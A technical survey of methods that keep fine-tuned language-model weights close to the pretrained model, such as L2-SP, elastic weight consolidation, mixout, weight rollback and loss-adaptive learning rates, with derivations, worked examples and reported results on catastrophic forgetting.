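# Keeping fine-tuned weights close to the pretrained model: methods, theory and evidence on forgetting

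## Why do models forget when they are fine-tuned, and why might staying close help?

Fine-tuning is further training of a trained model on a smaller, more specific set of data. Developers use it to prepare a general language model for narrower tasks, such as answering tax questions or writing code in a house style. It often damages the model's earlier skills and can also damage its safety behaviour, as *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) notes. One family of remedies limits how far the model's weights, its internal numbers, can move during fine-tuning. The simplest version needs only a copy of the original model, and is justified by a short calculus argument whose assumptions hold only some of the time.

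Those internal numbers are the weights, or parameters. A language model uses arithmetic to turn a piece of text into a probability for every possible next word, and the weights, often billions of them, are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic. The training loss measures how badly the model predicts its training text. For each word, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct word, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and 0.1 gives 2.30. Gradient descent calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this on batch after batch of text.

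A modern assistant is trained in stages. Pretraining on a very large and broad collection of text gives the model its general knowledge. Later stages teach it to follow instructions and, in safety training, to decline dangerous requests. Fine-tuning begins at the resulting weights, called the starting weights θ₀, and ends at new weights θ. The difference, δ = θ − θ₀, is the update.

### Catastrophic forgetting

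Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier abilities or behaviour caused by training on something new. McCloskey and Cohen described it in 1989 with a small network that learned arithmetic. They trained it on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one until it answered them all correctly, then on the 17 that involve a two. After one round of training on the second set, it was already getting sums from the first set wrong, even 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid loss of well-learned material. French's 1999 review, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, credits these two papers with bringing the problem to the field's attention.

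In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) explain that models forget because weights that matter for the old task change to meet the objectives of the new one. The same weights support many abilities, but the loss on the new data has no term for the old data, so it does not penalize a step that improves the new task and ruins the old one.

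Fine-tuning may remove a behaviour before it removes the ability behind it. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (Ruscio, Nabarro and Thompson, 2026) splits the loss on old questions into confusion among the old answers and leakage of probability to outputs outside that set. In three families of language models, the leakage grew during fine-tuning, while the models usually got better at telling the old answers apart. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports a related difference in timing, in transformers pretrained on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned on text generated without some of its rules. Use of the deleted rules in the models' output faded quickly, but the ability to use those rules in context to predict which continuations they allow deteriorated only after much longer fine-tuning. A low score after fine-tuning can therefore mean either that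 the model has lost an ability or only that it has stopped showing it.

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes examples of earlier tasks into the new training data so that each update accounts for both. *Forgetting in Language Models* reports that replaying pretraining data greatly reduces forgetting in both base and instruction-tuned models. But replay requires the old data or a substitute generated from the model, and a developer who downloads a finished model usually has only the weights. Staying close to the pretrained weights is appealing in practice because it can be done with those weights alone.

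### Why a small move should be safe

Let L_old be the loss on the old task, which might be predicting general text or refusing dangerous requests. Near the starting weights a Taylor expansion approximates it:

L_old(θ₀ + δ) ≈ L_old(θ₀) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here g is the gradient of the old loss at θ₀, a list with one slope per weight. The term gᵀδ multiplies each slope by the movement of its weight and sums the results. The Hessian, H, is a square table of second derivatives, which describe how the slopes change as the weights move. The last term measures how much the old loss curves upward along the update.

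If earlier training ran until the old loss stopped falling, the slopes are close to zero and the middle term drops out. The damage is then about ½ δᵀHδ. At a minimum the loss curves upward or stays flat in every direction, so H has a set of perpendicular directions with curvatures λ₁, λ₂ and so on (its eigenvalues), none of them negative. Write cᵢ for the distance that δ covers along the i-th direction. Then

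½ δᵀHδ = ½ Σ λᵢcᵢ² ≤ ½ λ_max Σ cᵢ² = ½ λ_max ‖δ‖²

where λ_max is the largest curvature and ‖δ‖ is the length of the update. Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, derived this bound for networks that learn one task after another. To keep the damage below some amount ε, it is enough to keep ‖δ‖ below √(2ε/λ_max), and halving the distance cuts the ceiling on the damage to a quarter. Nobody needs to know anything about the new task for this to hold.

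By the same formula, distance alone is a crude measure of forgetting, because the direction of a move matters as much as its length. Suppose a model has two weights, with curvatures of 100 and 0.01. Moving the first by 0.1 raises the old loss by 0.5, while moving the second ten times as far raises it by only 0.005. Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that the increase reaches the bound only when the update lies along the direction of highest curvature, and that the bound is probably loose because a random update in a space with very many dimensions is almost perpendicular to any one direction. Fine-tuning updates are not random, however, so this argument may not hold for them.

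Ideally, one would compute H and penalise movement only along its steep directions. But for a model with a billion weights, H has 10¹⁸ entries, and *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls estimating or storing it infeasible for large language models. So the simplest proximity penalty, L2-SP, penalises movement in all weights equally, while elastic weight consolidation (EWC) estimates each weight's importance separately.

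*Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the quadratic formula on language models of 60 million parameters fine-tuned on computer code. It compared the actual rise in pretraining loss with ½ δᵀHδ, using the real update from each run as δ. The formula usually overestimated the damage, which is better than underestimating it if a method is meant to put a ceiling on forgetting. The estimate was accurate at small fine-tuning learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each step) but looser at large ones and for models with longer pretraining.

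Watts and colleagues also changed the curvature deliberately, by pretraining some models with sharpness-aware minimisation, which seeks weights whose neighbours also have low loss. After fine-tuning to the same loss on code, the pretraining loss of these models had risen by 0.1, against 0.5 for ordinary ones. Watts and colleagues attribute the smaller rise to a flatter loss in the direction of fine-tuning, not to shorter updates. Mirzadeh and colleagues got a similar result on scrambled images of handwritten digits by training the first task with settings that favour flat minima. Their forgetting score fell from 19.4 to 4.8 with the second task's settings unchanged. *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting* (2024) applies the same bound to language models and suggests curvature as a possible reason why safety tuning may fade more than tuning for skills.

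One weak point in the derivation is the assumption that g is zero. A model that has gone through safety training has probably moved off the minimum of its pretraining loss, and the upper bound on the damage then becomes ‖g‖‖δ‖ + ½ λ_max ‖δ‖². Short moves are still safe, but the damage can grow in proportion to distance even when the move is short.

A second limitation is that H is computed at the starting weights, but the curvature changes during training. *Interference and Retention in Continual Learning* (Störk, 2026) gives an exact version of the formula, which replaces H with a weighted average of the Hessian along the straight line from the old weights to the new. In Störk's experiments, the correlation between forgetting and the fixed-curvature prediction fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 in deeper networks. The averaged version brought it back to 1.00 in the setting where Störk tested it.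 However, the averaged version requires the final weights, so it can explain forgetting after training but can't predict it beforehand.

Su and Zhang (2026), in *When Can First-Order Models of Fine-Tuning Bound Forgetting?*, found the same problem with individual facts. They measured the margin by which the right answer beat its strongest rival, and a local model of that margin predicted the effect of small weight changes with a correlation of 0.974 or better. But five predictions of forgetting based on the local model failed. In the language model Qwen3-0.6B, forgetting a single fact took a weight change about 18 times larger than the largest at which they had validated the local model. I don't think this refutes the case for staying close to the pretrained weights, because it fits the claim that small changes are safe. It does mean that local models are of little use for studying changes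 large enough to make a model forget facts.

Finally, the direction in which fine-tuning moves the weights can change during training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) proves, under stated conditions, that a fine-tuning path that starts almost perpendicular to the directions safety depends on can still bend into them, because the curvature of the new task's loss turns the gradient. A limit on how far the weights move still applies whichever way the path turns.

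### Is there a good solution nearby?

Keeping the weights fixed at θ₀ would prevent forgetting but also learning, so staying close is useful only if some settings near θ₀ do the new task well. The curvature argument does not address whether such settings exist. Kirkpatrick and colleagues argued that they probably do, because a large network has so many weights that many different settings give the same performance, and one that solves the new task is therefore likely to lie close to the one that solved the old task. This is a plausibility argument, and it could fail for a network with little spare capacity.

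In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) tested weights close to the original ones by adding random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.001 per weight, to Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They measured the share of noisy copies that beat the original on a task, and this share rose steadily with model size. Good solutions were extremely rare near the weights of an untrained network. For models of up to 8 billion parameters, combining the answers of the best 50 random copies by vote mostly matched or beat standard post-training methods at equal training compute, though part of the gain came from better-formatted answers.

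This is good evidence that solutions exist nearby, with two qualifications. First, the copies that helped most on one task tended to hurt others, so a nearby solution is not necessarily harmless. Second, whether a solution counts as nearby depends on how distance is measured. Changing each of a billion weights by 0.001 produces an update with a Euclidean length of about 32, which a strict limit on total distance might rule out.

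In *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) fine-tuned 18 language models with LoRA, which freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small low-rank addition to each. They then replaced each addition's output with its average over many inputs, so that every input received the same constant adjustment. On 17 reasoning and knowledge tasks, this kept 85% of the gain from fine-tuning, which suggests that most of the new competence was already in the model and only needed to be activated. The figure dropped to 74% for a letter cipher and an arbitrary lookup table, whose rules the model could learn only from the new data. This evidence is indirect, since a change with few parameters can still move the weights far, but it suggests that the premise is most likely to fail on material that pretraining didn't cover.

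It also fails when the tasks conflict. If both tasks use the same features but need different outputs from them, no single setting of those weights satisfies both. In a linear simulation of such a case, Störk found that ordinary training raised the old task's loss by 13.94. Protecting the old task completely left the same amount of unlearned error on the new task, so the choice of method only determined which task had the error.

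### Measuring what was lost and what was gained

Users of a model never see its weights, only its outputs, and a long update may leave those almost unchanged. KL divergence measures the change in outputs. For an old distribution p and a new distribution q it is

KL(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ)

Suppose the starting model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and "no" 0.1, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.6 and 0.4. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), which is 0.365 − 0.139, or about 0.23. If the fine-tuned model gave 0.85 and 0.15 instead, the divergence would be about 0.01. Identical distributions give zero. Swapping the old and new distributions in the first case gives 0.31, so the order matters.

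KL divergence is closely tied to forgetting. If the old model's probabilities match the old data, fine-tuning raises the loss on that data by exactly the average KL divergence between the old and new models' predictions there, as Störk proves for the logarithmic loss used in language models. It matters which inputs are used to measure the divergence. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) measure it on the new task's inputs, which requires no old data.

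Retention alone is not enough to rank methods, because a model that is never fine-tuned forgets nothing. Suppose one method reaches 60% on the new task and loses two points on old benchmarks, while another reaches 80% and loses five. If the second had been stopped at 60%, it might have lost only one point. Methods should therefore be compared by their learning-forgetting frontiers, meaning the best retention of old abilities that each method reaches at each level of new-task performance. Shenfeld and colleagues traced the frontier by training dozens of models under different settings for each method. Watts and colleagues varied the fine-tuning learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻² and, among the runs that reached a given loss on the new data, kept the one that had forgotten least.

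Varying the strength of a proximity penalty traces out its frontier. At zero strength, training is ordinary fine-tuning, and at a high enough strength the weights hardly move. Lowering the learning rate or stopping sooner also reduces how far the weights move and requires no extra computation, so a penalty is worth using only if its frontier lies above the one these simpler methods reach.

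## How does a penalty on distance from the starting weights work?

L2-SP adds one term to the training loss. If L_new(θ) is the loss on the new data, fine-tuning with L2-SP minimises

L_new(θ) + (α/2) ‖θ − θ₀‖²

The squared length ‖θ − θ₀‖² is the sum of the squared distances that the individual weights have moved, and α sets the strength of the penalty on that movement. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018) introduced the name L²-SP, where SP stands for "starting point", in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) traces the idea back to Chelba and Acero in 2004 and Daumé in 2007, and calls it pre-trained weight decay.

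The gradient of this sum is ∇L_new(θ) + α(θ − θ₀), so one step of gradient descent with learning rate η becomes

θ ← θ − η∇L_new(θ) − ηα(θ − θ₀)

The last term moves every weight a fraction ηα of the way back to its starting value. The pull is zero at the start and grows in proportion to the displacement, like that of a spring. Training settles where this pull cancels the pull of the new task.

The penalty also has a statistical reading. The loss is a negative log-likelihood, and Bayes' rule says that the log-probability of the weights given the data is the log-likelihood plus the log of the prior probability, up to a constant. Minimising the L2-SP objective therefore finds the most probable weights under a Gaussian prior centred on θ₀ with variance 1/α for each weight. With α = 100, the prior belief is that a typical weight needs to move by about 0.1. (This assumes that L_new is a sum over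 examples. If it is an average over n of them, the variance is 1/(nα).)

Chen, Hou and colleagues (2020), in *Recall and Learn*, derive the same penalty from the old task's loss. They start with its quadratic approximation, ½ δᵀHδ, and keep only the diagonal of H, which they estimate with the Fisher information. Computing the Fisher information requires pretraining data, which they assume is unavailable, so they set every diagonal entry to the same value. This reduces the approximation to a constant times ‖θ − θ₀‖². On this reading, L2-SP is joint training on both tasks, with the old loss replaced by a quadratic that is equally steep in every direction.

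The penalty adds little computation. Li and colleagues put the extra arithmetic at less than 1% per training step for ResNet-101, an image-recognition network. It mainly requires more memory, because the starting weights, θ₀, have to stay available throughout training. For a model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each, the copy of θ₀ takes 14 gigabytes. AdamW, which *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) describes as the standard reference optimiser for language models, already stores two running averages per weight. At four bytes each, these take 56 gigabytes, so the copy is a quarter of the size of the optimiser's own storage. LoRA needs no extra copy, since the frozen original matrices are already in memory.

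### The difference from weight decay

Ordinary weight decay uses the penalty (α/2)‖θ‖², which pulls the weights towards zero. That is reasonable for a network trained from scratch, whose weights start near zero. A pretrained model's weights are usually far from zero, so the same penalty pulls them away from their pretrained values. Suppose a weight starts at 2 and the new data gives it no gradient. L2-SP leaves it at 2, while weight decay shrinks it a little at every step.

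The shrinkage can do harm. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes adding vocabulary for Indian languages to a pretrained model, with the aim of training only the new rows of its word tables. The gradients of the inherited rows were set to zero, but AdamW's weight decay kept acting on those rows, and they drifted by about 4% over 8,000 steps. After this run, the model scored 34.0% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending to a short passage, compared with 79.0% for the original model. Decay does not explain the whole fall, because adding the new rows had already lowered the score by 7.5 points before any training. The developers then restored the inherited rows from a saved copy after every step, and the final run got back to 79.0%.

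A layer added for fine-tuning has no pretrained weights to stay close to. For example, a classifier trained on 1,000 kinds of object needs a new output layer to tell 120 breeds of dog apart, and that layer starts with random weights. Li and colleagues gave the new layer a separate penalty, (β/2)‖θ_out‖², which pulls its weights towards zero, and cross-validation selected β = 0.01 every time. Language models that generate text normally keep their output layer, so for them this problem arises mainly when developers extend the vocabulary.

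### A model with two weights

Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, that both start at 0. The old loss is ½(10a² + 0.1b²), so it curves a hundred times more sharply along a than along b. The new loss is ½(a + b − 1)², which is zero whenever a + b = 1.

Under plain gradient descent, both weights get the same gradient from the new loss, so they rise together and stop at (0.5, 0.5). The new loss is then zero, but the old loss has risen from 0 to 1.26, almost entirely because of a.

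With L2-SP, the gradient for a is a + b − 1 + αa, and the gradient for b has the same form. Setting both to zero gives a = b = 1/(2 + α).

| α | a = b | New loss | Old loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.32 |

The uniform penalty therefore improves retention at the expense of new-task performance. In this example the trade-off is a poor one, because the point (0, 1) does the new task perfectly with an old-task loss of only 0.05. L2-SP doesn't reach that point for any value of α, because its penalty depends only on distance from the start, which is 1 for (0, 1) and 0.71 for (0.5, 0.5). Elastic weight consolidation would penalize movement much less in b than in a, so it ends up close to (0, 1).

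Li and colleagues give the general rule for a quadratic new loss in an appendix. Along a direction in which the new loss has curvature h, L2-SP covers a share h/(h + α) of the distance from the starting weights to the new task's optimum. In the example, h is 2 along the line a = b, so L2-SP covers half the distance when α = 2. The formula does not include the old loss, so L2-SP reduces movement most where the new task gains least from it, whether or not that movement would have hurt the old task.

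### Tests on image classifiers

Li and colleagues tested L2-SP on ResNets pretrained on either ImageNet (photographs of objects) or Places365 (photographs of scenes). The new tasks were to classify 67 kinds of indoor scene, 120 breeds of dog, and the Caltech 256 object categories with 30 or 60 training images each. They chose α by cross-validation and averaged new-task accuracy over five runs. To measure forgetting, they put the original output layer back on the fine-tuned network and tested it on the source task, where the pretrained models had scored 76.7% (ImageNet) and 54.7% (Places365). The table gives new-task accuracy and the change in source-task accuracy, both in percentage points. "Fisher" is L2-SP with each weight's penalty scaled by its Fisher information, as in elastic weight consolidation.

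| New task | New: weight decay | New: L2-SP | New: Fisher | Source: weight decay | Source: L2-SP | Source: Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 79.6 | 84.2 | 84.0 | −24.1 | −5.3 | −4.9 |
| Dogs | 81.4 | 85.1 | 85.1 | −14.1 | −4.7 | −4.2 |
| Caltech, 30 images | 81.5 | 83.5 | 83.3 | −15.4 | −4.2 | −3.6 |
| Caltech, 60 images | 85.3 | 86.4 | 86.0 | −16.9 | −3.6 | −3.2 |

L2-SP did better on both counts, which the two-weight example would not suggest. But that example uses training loss, while these results are accuracies on unseen images. A network with millions of weights and 30 pictures per category can easily overfit, and a prior centred on good features reduces that. The Caltech rows fit this explanation, since the gain was 2.0 points with 30 images per category and 1.1 with 60. With plentiful data there is less overfitting to prevent, so the penalty's drawback should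 become more visible.

The baseline used weight decay, which itself pushes the network away from its starting weights, so the decay may have caused some of the 14 to 24 points lost on the source task. Li and colleagues also tuned α for accuracy on the new task, so the table shows one point per method rather than the full trade-off between learning and forgetting.

Fisher weighting did not improve accuracy on the new tasks, and it reduced the loss on the source task by only about half a point. Li and colleagues had expected more. They suggested that a weight's importance to the source task matters little when only the new task counts, and they recommended plain L2-SP as the standard baseline.

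Li and colleagues also tried penalties that can keep some weights exactly at their starting values. An L1 penalty, α Σ|θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ|, has the same slope at any distance, so a weight leaves its starting value only if the slope of the new task's loss there is steeper than α. A group version treats all the weights that feed one channel of the network together, so a whole feature detector either stays fixed or is free to change. Both penalties did rather poorly, and in one setting worse than weight decay. They attribute this to the optimisation, because the slope of these penalties jumps at θ₀, where training begins. The L1 penalty also has a more basic limit. In the two-weight example, every non-negative pair with a + b = 1 − α has the same L1-penalised loss, so the penalty does not favour moving b over a. The L1 version is still used as a comparison method for language models, for instance with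 a strength of 10⁻⁶ in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning* (2025).

### What Adam does to the penalty

The update at the start of this section assumes plain gradient descent, but language models are usually trained with Adam or AdamW, which give each weight its own step size. Adam keeps a running average m of a weight's gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and moves the weight by about η·m/√v.

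If the penalty is part of the loss, its gradient goes through the same division. Suppose two weights have moved equally far, but one typically has gradients of size 1 and the other of size 0.01. After the division, the penalty's pull on the first weight is a hundred times weaker than on the second. Chen and colleagues point out that weights with large gradients get a relatively small penalty.

Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, had dealt with the same problem for decay towards zero. Their solution, AdamW, applies the decay outside the division. Centred on the starting weights, it reads

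θ ← θ − η·m/√v − ηα(θ − θ₀)

The decoupled version moves every weight back towards its starting value by the same fraction of the remaining distance per step, but it no longer optimises the L2-SP objective. If v is treated as fixed, the coupled version converges where ∇L_new + α(θ − θ₀) = 0, as L2-SP requires, because dividing by √v scales both terms equally and changes only how fast each weight moves. The decoupled version converges where ∇L_new + α√v(θ − θ₀) = 0, so the penalty differs between weights and is strongest where the new task's gradients are large. Loshchilov and Hutter prove the corresponding result for decay towards zero. Since v comes from the new data, there is no particular reason for it to match a weight's importance to the old task. A value of α from one implementation is also a poor guide to the value needed in another.

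Some later methods vary the penalty's strength during training. *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2024) argues that L2-SP acts on all weights at every step, so a large α prevents a good fit and a small α restrains the weights too little. It proposes selective projection decay, which applies the penalty only at steps where a given condition holds.

### Mixout, RecAdam and weight rollback

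Mixout reaches a similar penalty through randomness. In Lee, Cho and Kang (2019), in *Mixout*, each training step temporarily puts a random share p of the weights back to their pretrained values. The others have their displacement from θ₀ multiplied by 1/(1 − p), so that the average over many draws is still the current model. What the randomness adds is variance. For a weight with displacement δ, the variance is δ²·p/(1 − p), and on a loss with curvature m this raises the expected loss by

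½ · m · p/(1 − p) · δ²

which is an L2-SP penalty with α = mp/(1 − p). In the two-weight example m is 1 for both weights, so mixout with p = 2/3, drawn independently for each weight, gives exactly the L2-SP solution for α = 2. In a real network m changes along the way, and Lee and colleagues call the penalty adaptive for that reason. Their theorem assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks do not have. The curvature is also that of the new loss, so mixout has no information about the old task either.

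Lee and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large, a language model with 340 million weights, 20 times on each of four small language-understanding tasks. On the task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, the mean score was 38.8 with dropout and weight decay, 48.1 with a penalty on distance from the pretrained weights, at the best of four strengths, and 57.9 with mixout. Much of the gain came from avoiding failed runs. In one comparison on this task, seven runs ended at chance level with the standard recipe, six with the distance penalty and one with mixout. The distance penalty produced the best single run, at 65.6. On a larger data set, results hardly differed from those of the standard recipe.

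All of those scores are for the new task. Lee and colleagues tested retention only on a small network trained on one set of handwritten digits and then fine-tuned on another. Raising p kept the weights closer to their starting values but didn't improve retention. Accuracy on the original digits fell from 99.2% to about 72% whatever the value of p, and it fell further with dropout.

RecAdam, the optimiser from Chen and colleagues, uses the decoupled penalty and weakens it during training. The loss is λ(t)·L_new + (1 − λ(t))·(γ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖², where λ(t) rises from near 0 to near 1 along an S-shaped curve, so the emphasis shifts from staying near the pretrained weights to learning the new task. With BERT-base, RecAdam raised the average score on eight language-understanding tasks from 83.2 to 84.3, and the gain was larger on the four with under 10,000 examples. Chen and colleagues describe this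 as less forgetting, but they measured forgetting as the Euclidean distance from the pretrained weights and never tested an old task. Because the penalty is almost zero by the end of the schedule, a long enough run would let the weights drift as in ordinary fine-tuning.

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One Step Learning, One Step Review*, criticise L2-SP for what they call a delay defect. It computes the pull from where the weights were before the current gradient step, so even at full strength the model ends each step one gradient away from θ₀. Their method, OLOR, takes the gradient step first and then rolls the result back:

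θ ← (1 − λ)(θ − η∇L_new) + λθ₀

At λ = 1 this gives θ₀ exactly. OLOR also makes the rollback strongest in the early layers, which detect general features such as colour and texture, and decreases it gradually to zero in the last layer. It stores the difference θ − θ₀ instead of θ₀, which takes the same amount of memory.

On a vision transformer trained with Adam, OLOR beat L2-SP by 0.2 to 6.9 points across eight image data sets. On a convolutional network trained with plain gradient descent and momentum, the margin was never more than 2 points and usually under 1. The delay is unlikely to be the main reason for the larger gains, because multiplying out the formula shows that the rollback is an L2-SP step with the learning rate multiplied by 1 − λ, a 1% reduction when λ = 0.01. Adam's distortion of the ordinary penalty and the layer-by-layer strengths fit the pattern better, though the two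 networks differ in other ways and Huang and colleagues point to the convolutional network's greater stability. *Neural Network Optimization Reimagined* (2026) has since built weight rollback into a broader optimiser, DualOpt.

### Small steps and early stopping

Even without a penalty, the weights stay close to their starting values if the training steps are small or few. Adam moves each weight by at most roughly the learning rate per step, so 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ move any weight by at most about 0.01.

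Early stopping has a similar effect to L2-SP. On a quadratic new loss, gradient descent in small steps covers a share 1 − e^(−ht) of the way to the optimum along a direction of curvature h, where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. L2-SP covers h/(h + α). With α = 1/t, the two shares are nearly the same where h is small, and both approach 1 where it is large. In the two-weight example, gradient descent moves along the line a = b and passes through (0.25, 0.25) and (0.4, 0.4), which are exactly the L2-SP results for α = 2 and α = 0.5. Stopping at either point gives the same weights as L2-SP without a penalty or a copy of θ₀. Li and colleagues report that L2-SP still helped on top of early stopping on their image tasks, so the equivalence does not carry over fully to real networks.

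The learning rate affects where training ends up as well as how fast it gets there. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four language models of about a billion weights at a range of learning rates and compared them at equal training loss on the new data. Those trained at higher learning rates did worse on six tests of general ability, and their internal activations had rotated further from those of the original model.

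Rofin and colleagues explain this by examining how rotation and loss change along individual updates. Rotation grew roughly in proportion to the length of a step, but each further increase in length reduced the loss by less. For example, if a step of length s lowers the loss by s − s²/2, a step of 1 lowers it by 0.5 and a step of 0.5 lowers it by 0.375, which is three-quarters of the reduction with half the drift. Many small steps therefore reach a given loss with less drift than a few large ones. Most of the difference arose early in training.

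*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) found the same main effect in Llama-3.1-8B, where larger learning rates could improve the new task but substantially reduced earlier abilities. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found an exception when it trained Qwen3-14B-Base on reasoning examples for one pass through the data. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, the model's score for following precise instructions fell from 64.2% to 54.3%. At 10⁻⁵ it fell to 40.5%, even though the model had also learned less, scoring 28.7% on a mathematics competition against 44.3% at the higher rate. A second pass at the lower rate barely improved instruction-following. A half-learned style of answering may do more damage than a fully learned one, in which case staying closer to the starting weights is not automatically safer.

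A constant small learning rate also slows learning throughout, even when larger steps would do little harm. In *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tie the learning rate η to the current loss L on the new data. The gradient of this loss is the gap between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, multiplied by a factor that they assume is bounded. Pinsker's inequality limits the gap to √(2L), so the length of a step is at most a constant times η√L. To leading order, the rise in the loss on the old data is also at most a constant times η√L. Their schedule, FINCH, sets η = κ/√L, with κ constant, which makes this bound the same for every step. When the loss is 4, the learning rate is half what it would be at a loss of 1. After T steps, the total forgetting is at most proportional to Tκ. The proof is for plain gradient descent,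 while the experiments use AdamW with a smoothed loss and a cap on the learning rate.

Prashant and colleagues compared FINCH with ordinary fine-tuning, a small fixed learning rate, and an L2 penalty on distance from the pretrained weights. The tasks were learning facts about invented authors, answering chemistry questions, and following instructions in Galician. In each cell below, the first number is the percentage score on the new task and the second is the average change, in points, on four tests of general ability.

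| Task and model | Ordinary | L2 penalty | Small learning rate | FINCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts, Qwen3-4B | 83.5 / −9.6 | 83.5 / −5.4 | 65.8 / −1.5 | 83.3 / +0.1 |
| Facts, Llama-3-8B | 83.3 / −9.0 | 82.8 / −6.4 | 69.5 / −1.4 | 84.3 / −1.2 |
| Chemistry, Qwen3-4B | 62.5 / −10.9 | 57.5 / −11.0 | 56.7 / +0.6 | 65.0 / −1.6 |
| Chemistry, Llama-3-8B | 55.8 / −9.6 | 60.8 / −9.3 | 51.7 / −0.1 | 56.7 / +1.7 |
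| Galician, Qwen3-4B | 89.0 / −14.3 | 92.0 / −18.6 | 77.5 / −0.7 | 90.0 / −2.4 |
| Galician, Llama-3-8B | 97.0 / −8.5 | 97.0 / −8.7 | 94.0 / −1.8 | 98.5 / −0.5 |

FINCH cut total forgetting across the six rows by 93%, from 61.9 points with ordinary fine-tuning to 3.9. The L2 penalty cut it by 4%, to 59.4, and nearly all of its benefit was on the invented authors. Training with the small learning rate preserved old abilities about as well as FINCH, but the model learned clearly less, with the largest gap on the new facts.

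L2-SP did poorly here, but this was not yet a fair test of it. Prashant and colleagues tried only one penalty strength, 10⁻³, whereas they tuned FINCH's base learning rate by grid search and chose the small learning rate to keep forgetting under two points. If their penalty was decoupled, then at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ it would pull the weights back by only 0.000002% of their displacement at each step, or 0.002% over a thousand steps, which is practically no penalty. Chen and colleagues used a coefficient of 5,000. Comparing frontiers would require runs at many penalty strengths, with the learning rate tuned separately for each.

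## How does elastic weight consolidation decide which weights to hold?

L2-SP pulls on every weight equally hard, which is why it never reached the good solution in the two-weight model. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) pulls hardest on the weights that matter most to the old task. It minimises

L_new(θ) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θ₀ᵢ)²

where Fᵢ is an estimate of the importance of weight i to the old task, and λ sets how much the old task counts against the new one. If all the Fᵢ are equal, this is L2-SP. Kirkpatrick and colleagues, who introduced the method, describe the penalty as a spring on each weight, stiffer where the weight matters more. They took the idea of consolidation from neuroscience. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses grow and stay enlarged for months, and erasing the enlarged parts erases the skill.

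### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

Suppose a network has learned task A from data D_A, ending at weights θ₀, and now has to learn task B from data D_B. Bayes' rule splits the log-probability of the weights given both data sets into two terms and a constant:

log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) + constant

The first term on the right is the negative of the loss on task B. The second is the posterior after task A, which serves as the prior for task B. This second term contains all the information D_A provides about the weights, so a developer who knew it exactly could delete the old data and still train on both tasks.

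Nobody can compute that posterior for a large network. The Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian, in steps that Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, sets out. Training on task A ended at a peak of the posterior, so only the curvature term of its Taylor expansion remains:

−log p(θ | D_A) ≈ ½ (θ − θ₀)ᵀ H (θ − θ₀) + constant

This describes a Gaussian with mean θ₀ and precision (inverse variance) H. H is the Hessian of the old loss, summed over the old examples, plus a term from the original prior, which EWC ignores. In directions where the old loss curves steeply, the precision is high, and the weights can move only a little from θ₀ before they fit the old data poorly.

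H is far too large to compute, so EWC approximates it. If the network predicts task A almost perfectly, H is close to N_A·F, where N_A is the number of old examples and F is the Fisher information matrix. EWC keeps only the diagonal of F, which has one entry per weight. It also replaces N_A with the adjustable λ, because with finite data the Laplace approximation tends to underestimate how spread out the posterior is.

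If L_new is an average over N_B new examples, dividing the whole expression by N_B turns the factor N_A into N_A/N_B, which is the value the derivation implies for λ. For two tasks with equal amounts of data, λ should be about 1. If the λ that works best is far from 1, that suggests one of the approximations is poor.

### Fisher information and the change in outputs

Fisher information measures how much the model's output probabilities change when a weight changes slightly. For weight i it is

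Fᵢ = average over old inputs x of Σ_y p(y|x) · (∂ log p(y|x)/∂θᵢ)²

The sum runs over every possible output y and uses the model's own probabilities p(y|x), so the calculation requires old inputs but no correct answers. Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose the Fisher information because it equals the second derivative of the loss near a minimum, can be computed from first derivatives alone, and is never negative.

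It also has a direct connection to KL divergence, the measure of how far the new outputs differ from the old. Let s be the list of slopes of log p(y|x), one per weight, so that the full matrix F is the average of ssᵀ. Let S be the matrix of second derivatives of log p(y|x). For a small update δ,

log p_new ≈ log p_old + δᵀs + ½ δᵀSδ

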